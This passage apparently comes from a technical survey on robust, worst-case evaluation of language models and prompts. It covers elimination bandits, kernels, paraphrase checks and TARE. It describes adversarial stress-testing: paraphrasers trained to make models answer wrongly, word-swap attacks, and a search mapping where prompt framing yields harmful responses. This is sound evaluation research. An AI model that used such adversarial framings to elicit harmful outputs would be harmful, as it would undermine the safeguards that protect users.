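| A, wording 3 | A's 88 with A's 61 | 27 | 169 |
| A, wording 4 | A's 61 with B's 80 | 19 | 342 |
| C, all four wordings | C's 74 with B's 80 | 6 | 3,430 |
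| B, all four wordings | B's 80 with C's 74 | 6 | 3,430 |

The model with the best nominal score is eliminated after a tenth of the rounds. The procedure uses about 28,200 questions, compared with 41,200 if all 12 variants ran to the end. Most of the questions go to the close contest between B and C, because the wordings within each model score too similarly for any to be eliminated early.

Real runs would need more questions. Measured scores vary around the true ones, and if they err by as much as the bounds allow in the direction that makes a comparison harder, that comparison takes four times as many questions. The formula also assumes a single check after a number of questions fixed in advance. Dividing the 5% error probability among ten planned checks raises the number of questions needed by 37%. Wang and Scarlett use wider bounds that hold in all rounds at once.

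Many benchmarks are also too small for these bounds to be useful. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the bounds can't separate scores less than 25 points apart, so even A's large drop under wording 4 would not be enough to choose between A and B. A tester who cares only about those 198 questions can test every variant on all of them and get exact scores, apart from randomness in the answers.

### The gaps that set the cost

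Wang and Scarlett calculate how long each variant *j* stays in testing from three gaps:

- Δ′_j is the difference between the variant's score and the lowest score in its group.
- Δ″_j is the difference between the best group's worst-case score and that of the variant's own group.
- Δ_0 is the difference between the best group's worst-case score and the second best group's.

If a variant belongs to several groups, the smallest value over those groups counts. The largest of the three gaps, Δ_j, determines when testing of the variant stops, because the tester drops the variant as soon as any of the three reasons applies. A's wording 1 has gaps of 31, 19 and 6, so the tester drops it on being able to detect a 31-point difference. B's wording 4 has gaps of 0, 0 and 6, and the tester keeps it until the end.

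The theorem says that, with high probability, elimination finds the best group within a number of tests of order

Σ_j (1/Δ_j²) ln(*K*/ξ),

ignoring a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Its constants are large. With the value that Wang and Scarlett suggest for one free parameter, the theorem guarantees an answer in the running example only after about 1.6 million questions. In their experiments they replaced the theoretical bounds with the measured score plus or minus 1/√*n*, and the algorithm still found the right group in every run.

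Finding each group's worst member first and then comparing the worst members can take far more tests than necessary. In an example from Wang and Scarlett, one group's worst member scores 0.8 and the rest score between 0.9 and 1, while the other group's worst member scores 0.00999 and the rest score between 0.01 and 0.1. A few tests show that everything in the first group is better, but this method still has to tell 0.01 from 0.00999 to find the second group's worst member. In the running example, it would have to establish whether C scores lower under wording 3 or wording 4, a difference of one point. With the same bounds as before, it would use about 343,000 questions in all, 12 times as many as elimination.

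Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen (2016) measured this kind of waste in *Maximin Action Identification*, using simulations of a two-move game. A player picks one of two moves, the opponent replies, and each pair of moves has an unknown probability of winning. In one test, the first move won with probability 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the reply, and the second with probability 0.3 or 0.35. A standard method that looks for the worst of the four pairs needed about 6,260 games on average, 5,840 of them on the second move. A max-min method with the same type of bounds needed about 1,820, because it did not have to determine which reply to the second move was worse. When they changed the 0.35 to 0.6, making the worse reply to the second move obvious, both methods needed about 1,580 games.

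Wang and Scarlett also adapted StableOpt, applying its two rules to groups and their members. After *T* tests, this version reports a group whose worst-case score is within √(*K*/*T*) of the best, up to constant and logarithmic factors, however small the gaps are. In simulations with 100 options in ten groups, its best guess improved faster than elimination's, perhaps because it moved quickly to the promising groups. However, it took so long to confirm its answer that Wang and Scarlett let it stop within a tolerance of 0.01. It therefore suits a tester with a fixed budget, while elimination suits one who wants a stated error probability.

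### How many variants need sustained testing

Elimination keeps testing all four of C's wordings, although one bad wording is enough to rule C out. Researchers who compare simulated designs, such as alternative versions of a production system, have studied how to avoid these unnecessary tests. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) defines the best design as the one with the best worst-case mean over a finite set of plausible conditions. This is max-min selection with conditions in place of perturbations.

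*Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2025) proves that, for *k* candidates and *m* perturbations, only *k* + *m* − 1 of the *km* variants need unlimited testing as the budget grows: all *m* variants of the winner and one variant of each loser. The tester has to check all of the winner's variants because a low score on any one could remove it from first place. One variant that scores below the winner's worst is enough to rule out a loser, even if it isn't the loser's own worst.

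Their procedure tests every variant once. In each later round, it tests all the variants of the current leader and the worst-looking variant of every other candidate. The probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially as the budget grows. The proof assumes normally distributed results, whereas benchmark answers are usually marked right or wrong. *New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection* (Wan and Li, 2024) uses the same structure to derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget.

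In the running example, six of the twelve variants need sustained testing. Suppose the tester knew which six and wanted to show that all of B's wordings score above 77, while wording 4 of A and wording 4 of C score below 77. With the Hoeffding bounds, this takes about 5,780 questions on B, 3,430 on C's wording and 120 on A's. The total of about 9,300 is a third of what elimination used.

In practice, the tester has to find the bad wording first. All four of C's wordings score below B's 80, so any of them will do, but only one of A's scores that low. If A had 1,000 wordings and just one was bad, no method could avoid trying most of them. If half of them were bad, five picked at random would include a bad one 97% of the time. Wang and Scarlett acknowledge that their algorithm wastes tests when many wordings are bad, because it begins by testing every wording.

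### Sharing information between models

A kernel could further reduce the number of tests needed by letting a test of one model under one wording count as evidence about other models and wordings. Bogunovic and colleagues mention combining a kernel for candidates with a kernel for perturbations by adding or multiplying them.

Adding the two kernels would be a mistake here, because a function built from their sum has the form *g*(*x*) + *h*(θ), so each wording raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. All the models then share the same worst wording, and the worst-case ranking always equals the nominal one. Using the sum would therefore mean assuming the answer to the question under study. Evidence already contradicts that assumption, since Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score and raised another's.

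Multiplying the kernels allows each model to react differently to changes in wording. Two variants are then similar only if both their models and their wordings are similar, so two similarities of 0.9 give a combined similarity of 0.81. Saving tests depends on high similarity. By the posterior variance formula, measuring one variant exactly reduces the standard deviation of another by 56% if their similarity is 0.9, but by only 13% if it is 0.5.

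For a short list of models and wordings, the kernel is a table of similarities. To justify the numbers in it, the tester needs evidence of whether wordings that hurt one model also hurt the other, and by how much. Agreement on the original test is not enough, because two models can answer the same questions correctly and then fail under different rewordings. A tester could check the table by hiding some known results, predicting them from the rest and counting how often the true score falls inside the predicted bounds. The tester has to check the lowest scores separately, since bounds that hold for 95% of variants may fail on the rare collapses that decide a worst-case ranking.

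In the running example, suppose nobody has tested A under wording 4. A averages 90 under the other three wordings, and B and C score about 3 points below their own averages under wording 4. Predicting A's score under wording 4 from this pattern gives about 87, but its true score is 61. With the predicted score, max-min selection would wrongly choose A.

Tolochinsky and colleagues' method, PULSE, predicts the missing entries in a table of models and questions by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the results. It then removes the bias from wrong predictions with a correction calculated from questions the model has actually answered. If the correlation between predicted and true marks is ρ, the variance of the estimate is at most 1 − ρ² of its usual value, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by at least 81% and one of 0.5 by at least 25%. Tolochinsky and colleagues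 use PULSE to estimate average accuracy. It could also help a max-min search, because the elimination rules need only valid bounds for each variant, but every variant would still need some tests of its own.

### Methods that cut the cost of testing language models

Since 2024, researchers have developed several bandit methods for comparing language models, most of which look for the highest average score. *On Speeding up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou et al., 2025) combines a bandit algorithm with predictions of missing results and finds the best method with 5–15% of the usual resources. PULSE identifies the best model 95% of the time with up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E, the bandit algorithm that Zhou et al. use.

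Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, also account for some models costing more to run. Their method, GittinsEval, prioritizes candidates that look promising, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. It often finds a candidate close to the best for 1–2% of the cost of testing everything. It recommends the candidate with the highest estimate after subtracting one standard deviation, which allows for measurement error but doesn't protect against a later change of wording.

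*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* saves tests by giving every model not yet eliminated the same questions, which can cut costs by a factor of three. The saving is larger when models give similar answers. Suppose B scores 80% and C scores 74%, and their marks differ on only 10% of the questions. The variance of the measured difference is then 27% of what it would be if each model had answered its own random questions. A worst-case comparison can use the same method by giving every variant the same questions. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) uses pairwise preferences between answers instead of marks and looks for the model that beats each of the others head to head.

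Applying these methods to a worst-case problem without changing their objective can give the wrong answer. If a tester enters all 12 variants from the running example as separate candidates, the target is the variant with the highest average, which is A with wording 1, at 92. If the tester instead gives each question a random wording, A and B both average 82.75, so no number of tests will separate them.

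FormatSpread, a 2024 method that Xie and colleagues describe, comes closer to the worst-case problem. It uses a bandit algorithm to estimate the range of a model's performance over equivalent prompt formats, and the bottom of that range is a worst-case score. But it estimates this range for one model at a time, so running it on every candidate would repeat the mistake of finding each group's worst member before comparing groups.

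### Why a full ranking costs more

A buyer who needs only the best candidate can ignore the order of the rest. Suppose a fourth model, D, has a worst-case score of 60, one point below A's. A few hundred questions per variant are enough to show that A and D are worse than B, but ranking A and D correctly would take more than 120,000 questions on each model's worst variant.

Ranking every candidate by its worst case takes more testing than finding the best one. To show that one candidate ranks above another, the tester has to check all of the higher candidate's variants. The reasoning that Li and colleagues apply to the winner therefore applies to every candidate except the last. With 20 models and 50 wordings, finding the best requires sustained testing of 69 variants, while a full ranking requires it for 951.

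Producing a full ranking by average performance takes less testing. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, did so with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget. They use a sorting algorithm to choose which pairs of models to compare, instead of comparing every pair. For each comparison, they choose prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference, and reweight the results so that this choice doesn't bias the outcome.

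The comparison works like a pair of bets, one on each model, each starting with a stake of 1. Each human judgment raises one stake and lowers the other, and the comparison ends when either stake reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error probability. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The guarantee holds however often the tester checks the stakes, so the tester doesn't need to plan the checks in advance, as with the Hoeffding bounds. But the bets concern the average share of judgments each model wins, so a model that fails badly under one rare wording can still come first.

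## Defining the allowed changes to a prompt, and what breaks when they alter wording

Before calculating a worst-case score over prompts, a tester has to decide which changes the adversary may make. These might include making typing errors, altering the spacing or layout, reordering multiple-choice options, adding irrelevant context, paraphrasing the text or inserting instructions. Each choice gives a different perturbation set and may change which system ranks first.

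The amount of text an edit changes is a poor guide to the harm it does, so a set of allowed changes limited to small edits may still include harmful ones. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering only the format of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

| Type of change | Can a tester list every case? | How it might alter the task |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Yes, for one or two errors | The error may spell another word |
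| Spacing and format | Yes, for a stated set of formats | Layout may carry meaning, as in code |
| Order of options | Yes, 24 orders for four options | An option may refer to another, as in "both A and B" |
| Added context | Only for a fixed set of additions | The addition may turn out to be relevant |
| Paraphrase | No | Scope, emphasis or a condition may shift |
| Text from an attacker | No | The attacker intends it to |

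Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test set from 14 attack methods on five language tasks. In one example, adding a random web address to a question changed the answers of all three models they used to select examples. The same edit can be harmless in one task but not in another. They left such additions out of the task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates, because an added address might affect how similar the questions are.

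A tester who cares about several types of change can report a worst-case score for each. The lowest of these is the worst-case score across all the types, so reporting them separately loses no information. It also keeps one severe type of attack from hiding how the system performs under the others.

### Why addition is not the problem

In the theory of robust selection, the adversary makes an additive change by adding a vector δ of limited size to a point *x*. A vector can't be added to a sentence, so rewording a prompt is instead a semantic change, where the limit applies to the text's meaning.

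StableOpt can handle this difference because dist need not be a true distance, and the theorem that Bogunovic and colleagues proved covers finite domains as well as continuous ones. For prompts, dist can be 0 if the new wording is on a list of approved rewordings of *x*, and 2ε if it isn't. The argument behind the theorem never relies on the addition. (Their lower bound on the number of tests does assume ordinary distance, so it doesn't carry over to text.)

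The argument does rely on three other conditions:

1. The confidence bounds hold at every prompt, which requires a known kernel under which the score is smooth.
2. The algorithm can find the lowest bound among all the allowed rewordings, which requires a set that it can list or search.
3. The score measures the same task before and after the change. Otherwise the minimum compares answers to different questions.

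Rewording can break all three.

### Distance and smoothness

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Embedding distance is meant to compare meanings, using the vectors an embedding model produces. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and their cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Human raters had scored the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The cosine distances below come from one of the nine embedding models tested.

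| Compared with the original | Words edited | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | 3 | 0.18 |
| The original with "not" added | 1 | 0.06 |

The negation reverses the original sentence's meaning, yet it is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, both in words edited and in cosine distance. A limit of one edited word, or of 0.1 in cosine distance, allows the negation and excludes the paraphrase. A cosine limit of 0.2 allows both, and on either measure, any limit that allows the paraphrase also allows the negation. Eight of the nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close.

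The same pair causes trouble for the kernel. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on questions about the original sentence and 0.1 on the same questions about the negated one, because the marking scheme still expects the original answers. Take the kernel *k* = e^(−*d*), where *d* is now the cosine distance. The similarity to the original is 0.94 for the negation and 0.84 for the paraphrase. Two scores can't differ by more than *B*√(2 − 2*k*), so a drop of 0.8 at the negation requires *B* to be at least 2.34. With that *B*, the score on the paraphrase could differ from the original by up to 1.35, which is more than the full 0-to-1 scale. Other kernels that decline with embedding distance have the same defect, because they must allow at least as large a drop at the more distant paraphrase as they allow at the negation.

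Cao repeated the comparison on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the embeddings placed a sentence closer to its partner than to its negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes the same insensitivity to negation, and to antonyms.

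Cao's repair uses a set of examples to find the embedding dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations, then gives those dimensions more weight. This takes little compute because the embedding model stays the same. Cao uses the new weights only for tasks that involve negation, since other tasks depend more on topic. The new weights may also not help with a change from "maximum" to "minimum".

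A tester could instead remove reversed prompts by checking meaning first. The question is then whether scores vary smoothly over the prompts that remain. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this with a semivariogram, a tool from the statistics of geological surveys. For each cosine distance *d*, it gives half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts that far apart. They fitted the curve

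*V*(*d*) = *c*₀ + *c*₁(1 − e^(−*d*/*a*)),

where *c*₀ is measurement noise and *c*₁ is the variation that depends on distance. The range, *a*, sets how quickly two prompts' results stop being related, and the implied correlation between their accuracies is e^(−*d*/*a*).

| Task | Prompts | Range *a* | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling financial entities | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
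| Agent tasks in everyday apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The posterior variance formula implies that measuring one prompt exactly on the labelling task would halve the standard deviation for another prompt at a distance of 0.1. An exact measurement on either of the other two tasks would reduce the standard deviation by less than a fifth. At a distance of 0.3, the reduction is 23% for labelling and under 2% for the others. A kernel could therefore save many tests on one task and almost none on another, and the tester must test dozens of prompts before learning which case applies.

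The fitted correlation, e^(−*d*/*a*), is the squared exponential kernel with *l*² = *a*, because the squared straight-line distance between vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. StableOpt's guarantee covers this kernel but is of little use for embeddings with 3,072 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues argue that prompts differ in only a few ways that matter, which would make the problem much easier, but they don't estimate how many.

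Their evidence also bears only indirectly on paraphrases. The prompts were successive attempts by optimisation programs to raise one model's accuracy, so they differed in content as well as wording, and only the best attempts entered the sample. An average of squared differences can also stay low even if accuracy occasionally collapses. If 99 pairs of prompts differ by 3 points and one pair differs by 30, the root-mean-square difference is only 4.2 points, but the constant *B* has to be large enough to allow for the 30-point difference.

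In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) turn prompts into numbers before defining smoothness. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirect the request is and how much authority its writer claims, and an embedding model produces a longer vector. Munshi and colleagues say their claims about continuity apply to these spaces, not to edit distance. Converting a vector back to text remains a problem, because it may not be the embedding of any prompt.

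They mapped how harmful three models' responses were across a grid of the two ratings. Llama-3-8B gave harmful responses almost everywhere, while GPT-5-Mini never exceeded a moderate score of 0.50. For GPT-OSS-20B, safe and harmful cells were mixed together, so a slight change in framing could change whether the response was harmful. A kernel fitted to one of these models would misjudge another. The maps may look smoother than the scores are, because two prompts with the same ratings can get very different responses and the search keeps only the most harmful prompt it finds in each cell.

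Other research suggests that similarity of meaning is not the main reason models fail on the same prompts. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied different questions within a benchmark, not rewordings of one question. Similarity of meaning could partly explain which questions models got right, but the researchers thought common failure points were a more likely cause. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, found that harmful and harmless paraphrases overlapped heavily in length and grammatical complexity. Combined embeddings of the question and the model's answer differed between the two groups, but calculating them requires the answer, so the model must still be tested on each paraphrase.

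The simplest repair is to drop the kernel and treat every wording as unrelated to the others, as Wang and Scarlett's elimination method does, but each wording then needs its own tests. A kernel built from earlier results instead of from the text could still miss a collapse like A's under wording 4.

### The choice of paraphrasing program

Some perturbation sets are small enough to list, but they grow quickly. A prompt of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one wrong letter and about 3.1 million with two. If 20 of its words each have two acceptable synonyms, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Full paraphrases, which can also change sentence structure, cannot be listed completely.

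In practice, a program writes the paraphrases, and the minimum covers only the ones it produces. If StableOpt ran on these paraphrases, steps 1 and 2 would look for the lowest bound among them, and the guarantee would not cover any others, however natural.

Yu and colleagues trained a small language model, Hallucination-R1, to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another model answer wrongly. During training, a paraphrase received no reward if a judge model classified its meaning as changed. Otherwise, it received more reward for differing from other paraphrases of the same question and for causing a clear error. They then compared Hallucination-R1 with untrained paraphrasers, using the same answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same 323 questions, which Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original wording.

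| Paraphrasing program | Paraphrases judged equivalent | Questions failed with one paraphrase | Questions failed with at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 30% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 38% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 51% | 85% |
| Hallucination-R1 | 87% | 46% | 86% |

The answering model was the same for all five paraphrasing programs, yet its measured failure rate over five paraphrases ranged from 72% to 86%. Much of the variation seems to come from how many usable paraphrases each program writes, since a failure counts only if the judge accepts the paraphrase as equivalent. Dividing the failure rate for one paraphrase by the share judged equivalent gives between 45% and 52% for all five programs, though this is approximate because the share covers the whole benchmark. A program that often changes the meaning therefore makes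 the answering model look more robust than it is. The answering model is also fairly weak. GPT-5 failed on only 15% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when Hallucination-R1 wrote five paraphrases of each.

A paraphrasing program can also put some candidates at a disadvantage. Hallucination-R1 learned which paraphrases cause errors by testing them on Qwen2.5-3B. On the dataset that supplied the training questions, Qwen2.5-3B later failed on 87% of questions under at least one of five paraphrases, and the next worst model failed on 76%. The gap did not recur on two other datasets, so the evidence of unfairness is limited. Still, a tester who trains such a program against one candidate should also train one against each of the others.

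Filters narrow the set further. Wang and colleagues kept an automatic attack only if it worked on several models. This tends to remove weaknesses that only one candidate has, which are more likely than shared ones to reorder a ranking. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, to avoid near-copies. Their filter would discard a one-word replacement in a ten-word instruction, because 90% of the words stay the same. The swap of "excludes" for "lacks" was this kind of change.

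Different paraphrasing programs find some of the same weaknesses. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases and then tested it on paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions it answered correctly under every accepted paraphrase rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. If the two programs had found unrelated weaknesses, training on one program's paraphrases would not have helped so much with the other's.

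The fix is to combine paraphrases from several programs with wordings from real users, and to test every candidate on the same list. A longer list requires more testing, because each added wording creates another variant of the winner that needs sustained testing. Even a longer list is still only a sample of the paraphrases that users might write.

### When a rewording changes the question

*TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which turned a negative text into a positive one. A classifier that labels the new text positive is correct, but the scoring method counts the attack as a success.

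This kind of error can reverse a worst-case ranking. Suppose wording 4 in the running example specifies a slightly different task from the other three. Model A may have scored 61 because it followed the altered instruction, while B and C missed the change and gave the answers listed as correct in the marking scheme. Max-min selection would then reject A even though it followed the instruction more accurately than B and C.

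Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found that models often overlook such alterations. They swapped a decisive word in each of 50 programming problems, such as "max" for "min", and gave the altered problems to six leading models. They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems, which a correct solution to the altered problem should normally fail. Only 54% of the programs failed. The models also failed on 8–15% of the unaltered problems, so the share that adapted to the change was probably lower than 54%. An evaluator who mistook the altered prompts for paraphrases would have counted the other 46% as evidence of robustness.

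A series of small rewordings can also change a prompt's meaning, because the changes can add up. If each of ten steps moves a text by at most ε, the last version may be as much as 10ε from the first. In one of Ismailov and Asanova's problems, the task is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Their program replaced "characters" with "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". The first replacements are technical terms for written symbols, but phonemes are units of sound and morphemes are units of meaning. All six models kept producing the solution to the original problem.

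Research on repeated rewriting gives mixed evidence about how far texts drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes in phrasing, meaning or fact can accumulate until a text differs greatly from its source. In one example, a model repeatedly translated a news article from English into Thai and back. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before it. In such a process, the model never receives the original again, so it cannot correct an earlier mistake.

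*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that similarity to the original fell at the first paraphrase and then mostly held steady, so drift is not inevitable. But a steady similarity score is weak evidence that the meaning has been preserved, since a negation can score 0.94, as in Cao's example.

The fix is to write each paraphrase directly from the original and compare it with the original, not with the previous paraphrase. A program that searches for harmful wordings step by step has to build each wording from the previous one, so it must compare every new wording with the original. This adds at least one judgement per proposed wording, including wordings the search later abandons.

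Leaving out edits that change the task also discards useful information. Ismailov and Asanova argue that an evaluation should credit models for keeping the same answers under harmless edits and for changing them when the task changes. A tester can keep a second list of edits that deliberately reverse the task and score the results against new answers. Writing those answers takes extra work, but it lets the tester tell a robust model from one that ignores changes to the prompt.

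### Checking that two prompts ask for the same thing

The standard way to check whether a change preserves meaning is to ask people, but the result depends heavily on the question. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced an attack that replaces words with synonyms, asked judges whether each altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. It scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and reported averages of 0.91 and 0.86 on two datasets. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objected that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if the meanings differ. It proposed asking people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the change preserves the meaning, and requiring an average of at least 4.

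Stricter checks rejected many of the automatic attacks. Wang and colleagues gave each altered text to five annotators and required at least four to agree on the original label. Only about 10% of the texts passed. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants gave word-replacement attacks an average rating of 2.11 for preserving meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. Early reports of how easily such attacks fooled models therefore included some cases where the attack had changed the question. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because they used different attacks and texts.

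Modern language models write much better paraphrases. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked people whether pairs of wordings "ask the exact same thing", and their judgements matched its automatic check on 96.9–98.0% of 1,072 pairs. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators checked 328 paraphrased instructions and flagged nine, or 2.7%. The benchmark includes the flagged items by design. If the sample is representative, about 180 of its 6,554 instructions would be flagged.

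Even if only 3% of paraphrases accidentally change the question, they can greatly lower a model's worst-case score. Suppose that each question has 20 paraphrases and that each paraphrase has an independent 3% chance of changing the question. The chance that a question has at least one faulty paraphrase is then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. A perfect model that answers each paraphrase exactly as written would be marked wrong on those faulty paraphrases, so an adversary who picks the worst paraphrase of each question could cut its score to 54%. An inattentive model that misses the changes and always answers the original question would lose nothing. With five paraphrases per question, the perfect model would score 86%.

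Checking every pair by hand is practical only for short lists. If all candidates face the same 50 wordings of an instruction, three annotators need to make 150 judgements in total, however many candidates there are. With 20 paraphrases for each of 1,000 questions, they need to make 60,000. If an adversary writes separate paraphrases for each candidate, the number of judgements also grows with the number of candidates.

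Testers therefore rely on automatic checks, of which embedding similarity takes the least computation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, rewordings of a prompt had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the usual threshold of 0.80, but people scored them only 76 out of 100 on whether they required the same task. The negated polar bear sentence, at 0.94, would also pass that threshold.

Faghih and colleagues used two further checks. A language model judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. A smaller model then scored whether each text follows from the other, and both scores had to reach 0.75. Checking only whether the paraphrase follows from the original could miss a dropped condition. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that the questions were the same in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and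 judged the paraphrases, so it might miss its own mistakes. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks with several judges did not change their conclusions.

A judge becomes less reliable when a paraphrasing program has been trained on its verdicts. Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge during training, and it later accepted 87.5% of Hallucination-R1's paraphrases. Two other model judges accepted 83.7% and 85.8%, and people accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. That sample is too small to establish a difference, but we would expect this pattern from a program rewarded for satisfying one judge. Using a different judge for the final check reduces the risk and takes little extra work.

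Agreement on accepted paraphrases also doesn't measure how often a check rejects valid ones. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* asked people only about wordings that its automatic check had kept, so it couldn't estimate this error. Such rejections matter because unusual but valid phrasings may be the ones most likely to expose a weakness. To estimate both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, a tester can show people a sample of rejected pairs and give the judge some pairs known to differ by a "not" or a changed condition.

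Checking that the meaning is unchanged makes no sense for text from an attacker, because the attacker wants to change what the model does. The limits must instead specify which parts of the prompt the attacker can write and how much text they may add. The marking scheme must then follow the operator's task, regardless of any instructions in the inserted text.

### What a checked list can guarantee

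A tester with a finite list of checked rewordings does not need a metric or a kernel, and can use elimination to find the best candidate on that list with a known error probability.

There is no guarantee for wordings outside the list, because each model's lowest tested score is only an upper limit on its worst-case score. If an untested paraphrase reduced B's score to 50 and none reduced A's below 61, A would be the better choice, so even eliminating A depends on the list.

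A deployer can sometimes remove this gap by controlling the input. If users choose from a menu of 30 fixed requests, or a form inserts their details into a few templates, the model receives only instructions whose wording is on the list. The guarantee then covers every wording of the instructions, but not the text users type into the form. However, users can no longer phrase requests in their own way, which is the purpose of many chatbots.

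## Choosing a prompt that still works when reworded

Once a deployer has chosen a model, the remaining candidates are that model with different prompts. Other people may still edit the prompt the deployer picks. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes this for language models that extract facts from patient records, where the same model may run under a vendor's default prompt, an institution's template and local edits by individual teams.

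Choosing a prompt is closer to StableOpt's original problem than choosing between models is, because a reworded prompt is itself a prompt the deployer could have picked. But text has no natural distance, so the searcher needs another way to decide which rewordings count as close.

### How TARE searches

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, propose a method called TARE (Textual Sharpness-Aware Evolving). Let *L*(*p*) be the average loss of prompt *p* on a set of questions. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, this is 1 minus the accuracy. The semantic neighbourhood of *p* is

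*B*(*p*, ρ) = {*p*′ : *d*(*p*, *p*′) ≤ ρ},

where *d* measures how far two prompts differ in meaning and ρ is the radius. TARE aims for the prompt that achieves

min over *p* of max over *p*′ in *B*(*p*, ρ) of *L*(*p*′),

which is max-min selection written with losses instead of scores.

In theory, *d* could be an edit distance or an embedding distance, but in practice a language model determines the neighbourhood. It is instructed to produce slightly different versions of the prompt that keep its intent and might perform worse, with no numerical radius specified.

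Each round has four steps:

1. **Inner search.** The paraphrasing model writes three versions of the current prompt. TARE tests each on a batch of three questions and keeps the one with the highest loss.
2. **Proposal.** An optimiser model receives the current prompt, the worst paraphrase, both losses and written feedback on the failures. It proposes one revised prompt.
3. **Outer choice.** The paraphrasing model writes three new versions of both the current and the revised prompt. TARE prefers the prompt whose worst version has the lower loss on the same batch.
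4. **Acceptance.** TARE compares the old and new prompts' worst paraphrases on separate validation questions. It accepts the revision only if the loss falls by at least a set margin. Otherwise it tries more paraphrases or reduces the radius.

### One round on a counting prompt

Wan and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt for counting objects. In the prompt, the model is "a helpful counting assistant" that must think step by step and give only the final number. The first of three paraphrases changes "helpful" to "supportive" and "count" to "tally". The second uses the phrase "determine the number of objects", and the third uses "calculate how many objects there are". All three keep the persona, task, reasoning step and output format. The loss is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

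Wan and colleagues give no losses for these prompts, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the three paraphrases fail on two, one and none of the three questions. The "tally" version is the worst, with a loss of 0.67. The feedback is that the model wrote a sentence around the number, so the optimiser adds an instruction that the last line must contain only digits. Among the new paraphrases, the worst loss is 0.67 for the old prompt and 0.33 for the revised one, so the outer choice is the revision. If the old prompt's worst paraphrase fails on 19 of 100 validation questions and the revised prompt's worst fails on 12, TARE accepts the revision as long as the required margin is no more than 7 points.

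Three questions are too few to compare paraphrases reliably. If one paraphrase is 70% accurate and another 90%, and their errors are independent, the worse one scores lower on three questions only 53% of the time. Three paraphrases are also too few to be sure of including a harmful one. If one rewording in ten is harmful, three random ones will all be harmless 73% of the time.

The validation check helps with the first problem but not the second, and TARE reuses the same validation questions over 12 rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied similar loops that keep a revised prompt if it scores better on a reused set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on that set was too high by about 14 points with 16 questions, 7 with 64 and 2 with 256. TARE has 100 validation questions for most tasks, so its estimate of the worst-case loss is probably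 a few points too low. Stricter acceptance rules did not improve the final prompts in Hu and Tang's runs.

### Results on the original wording

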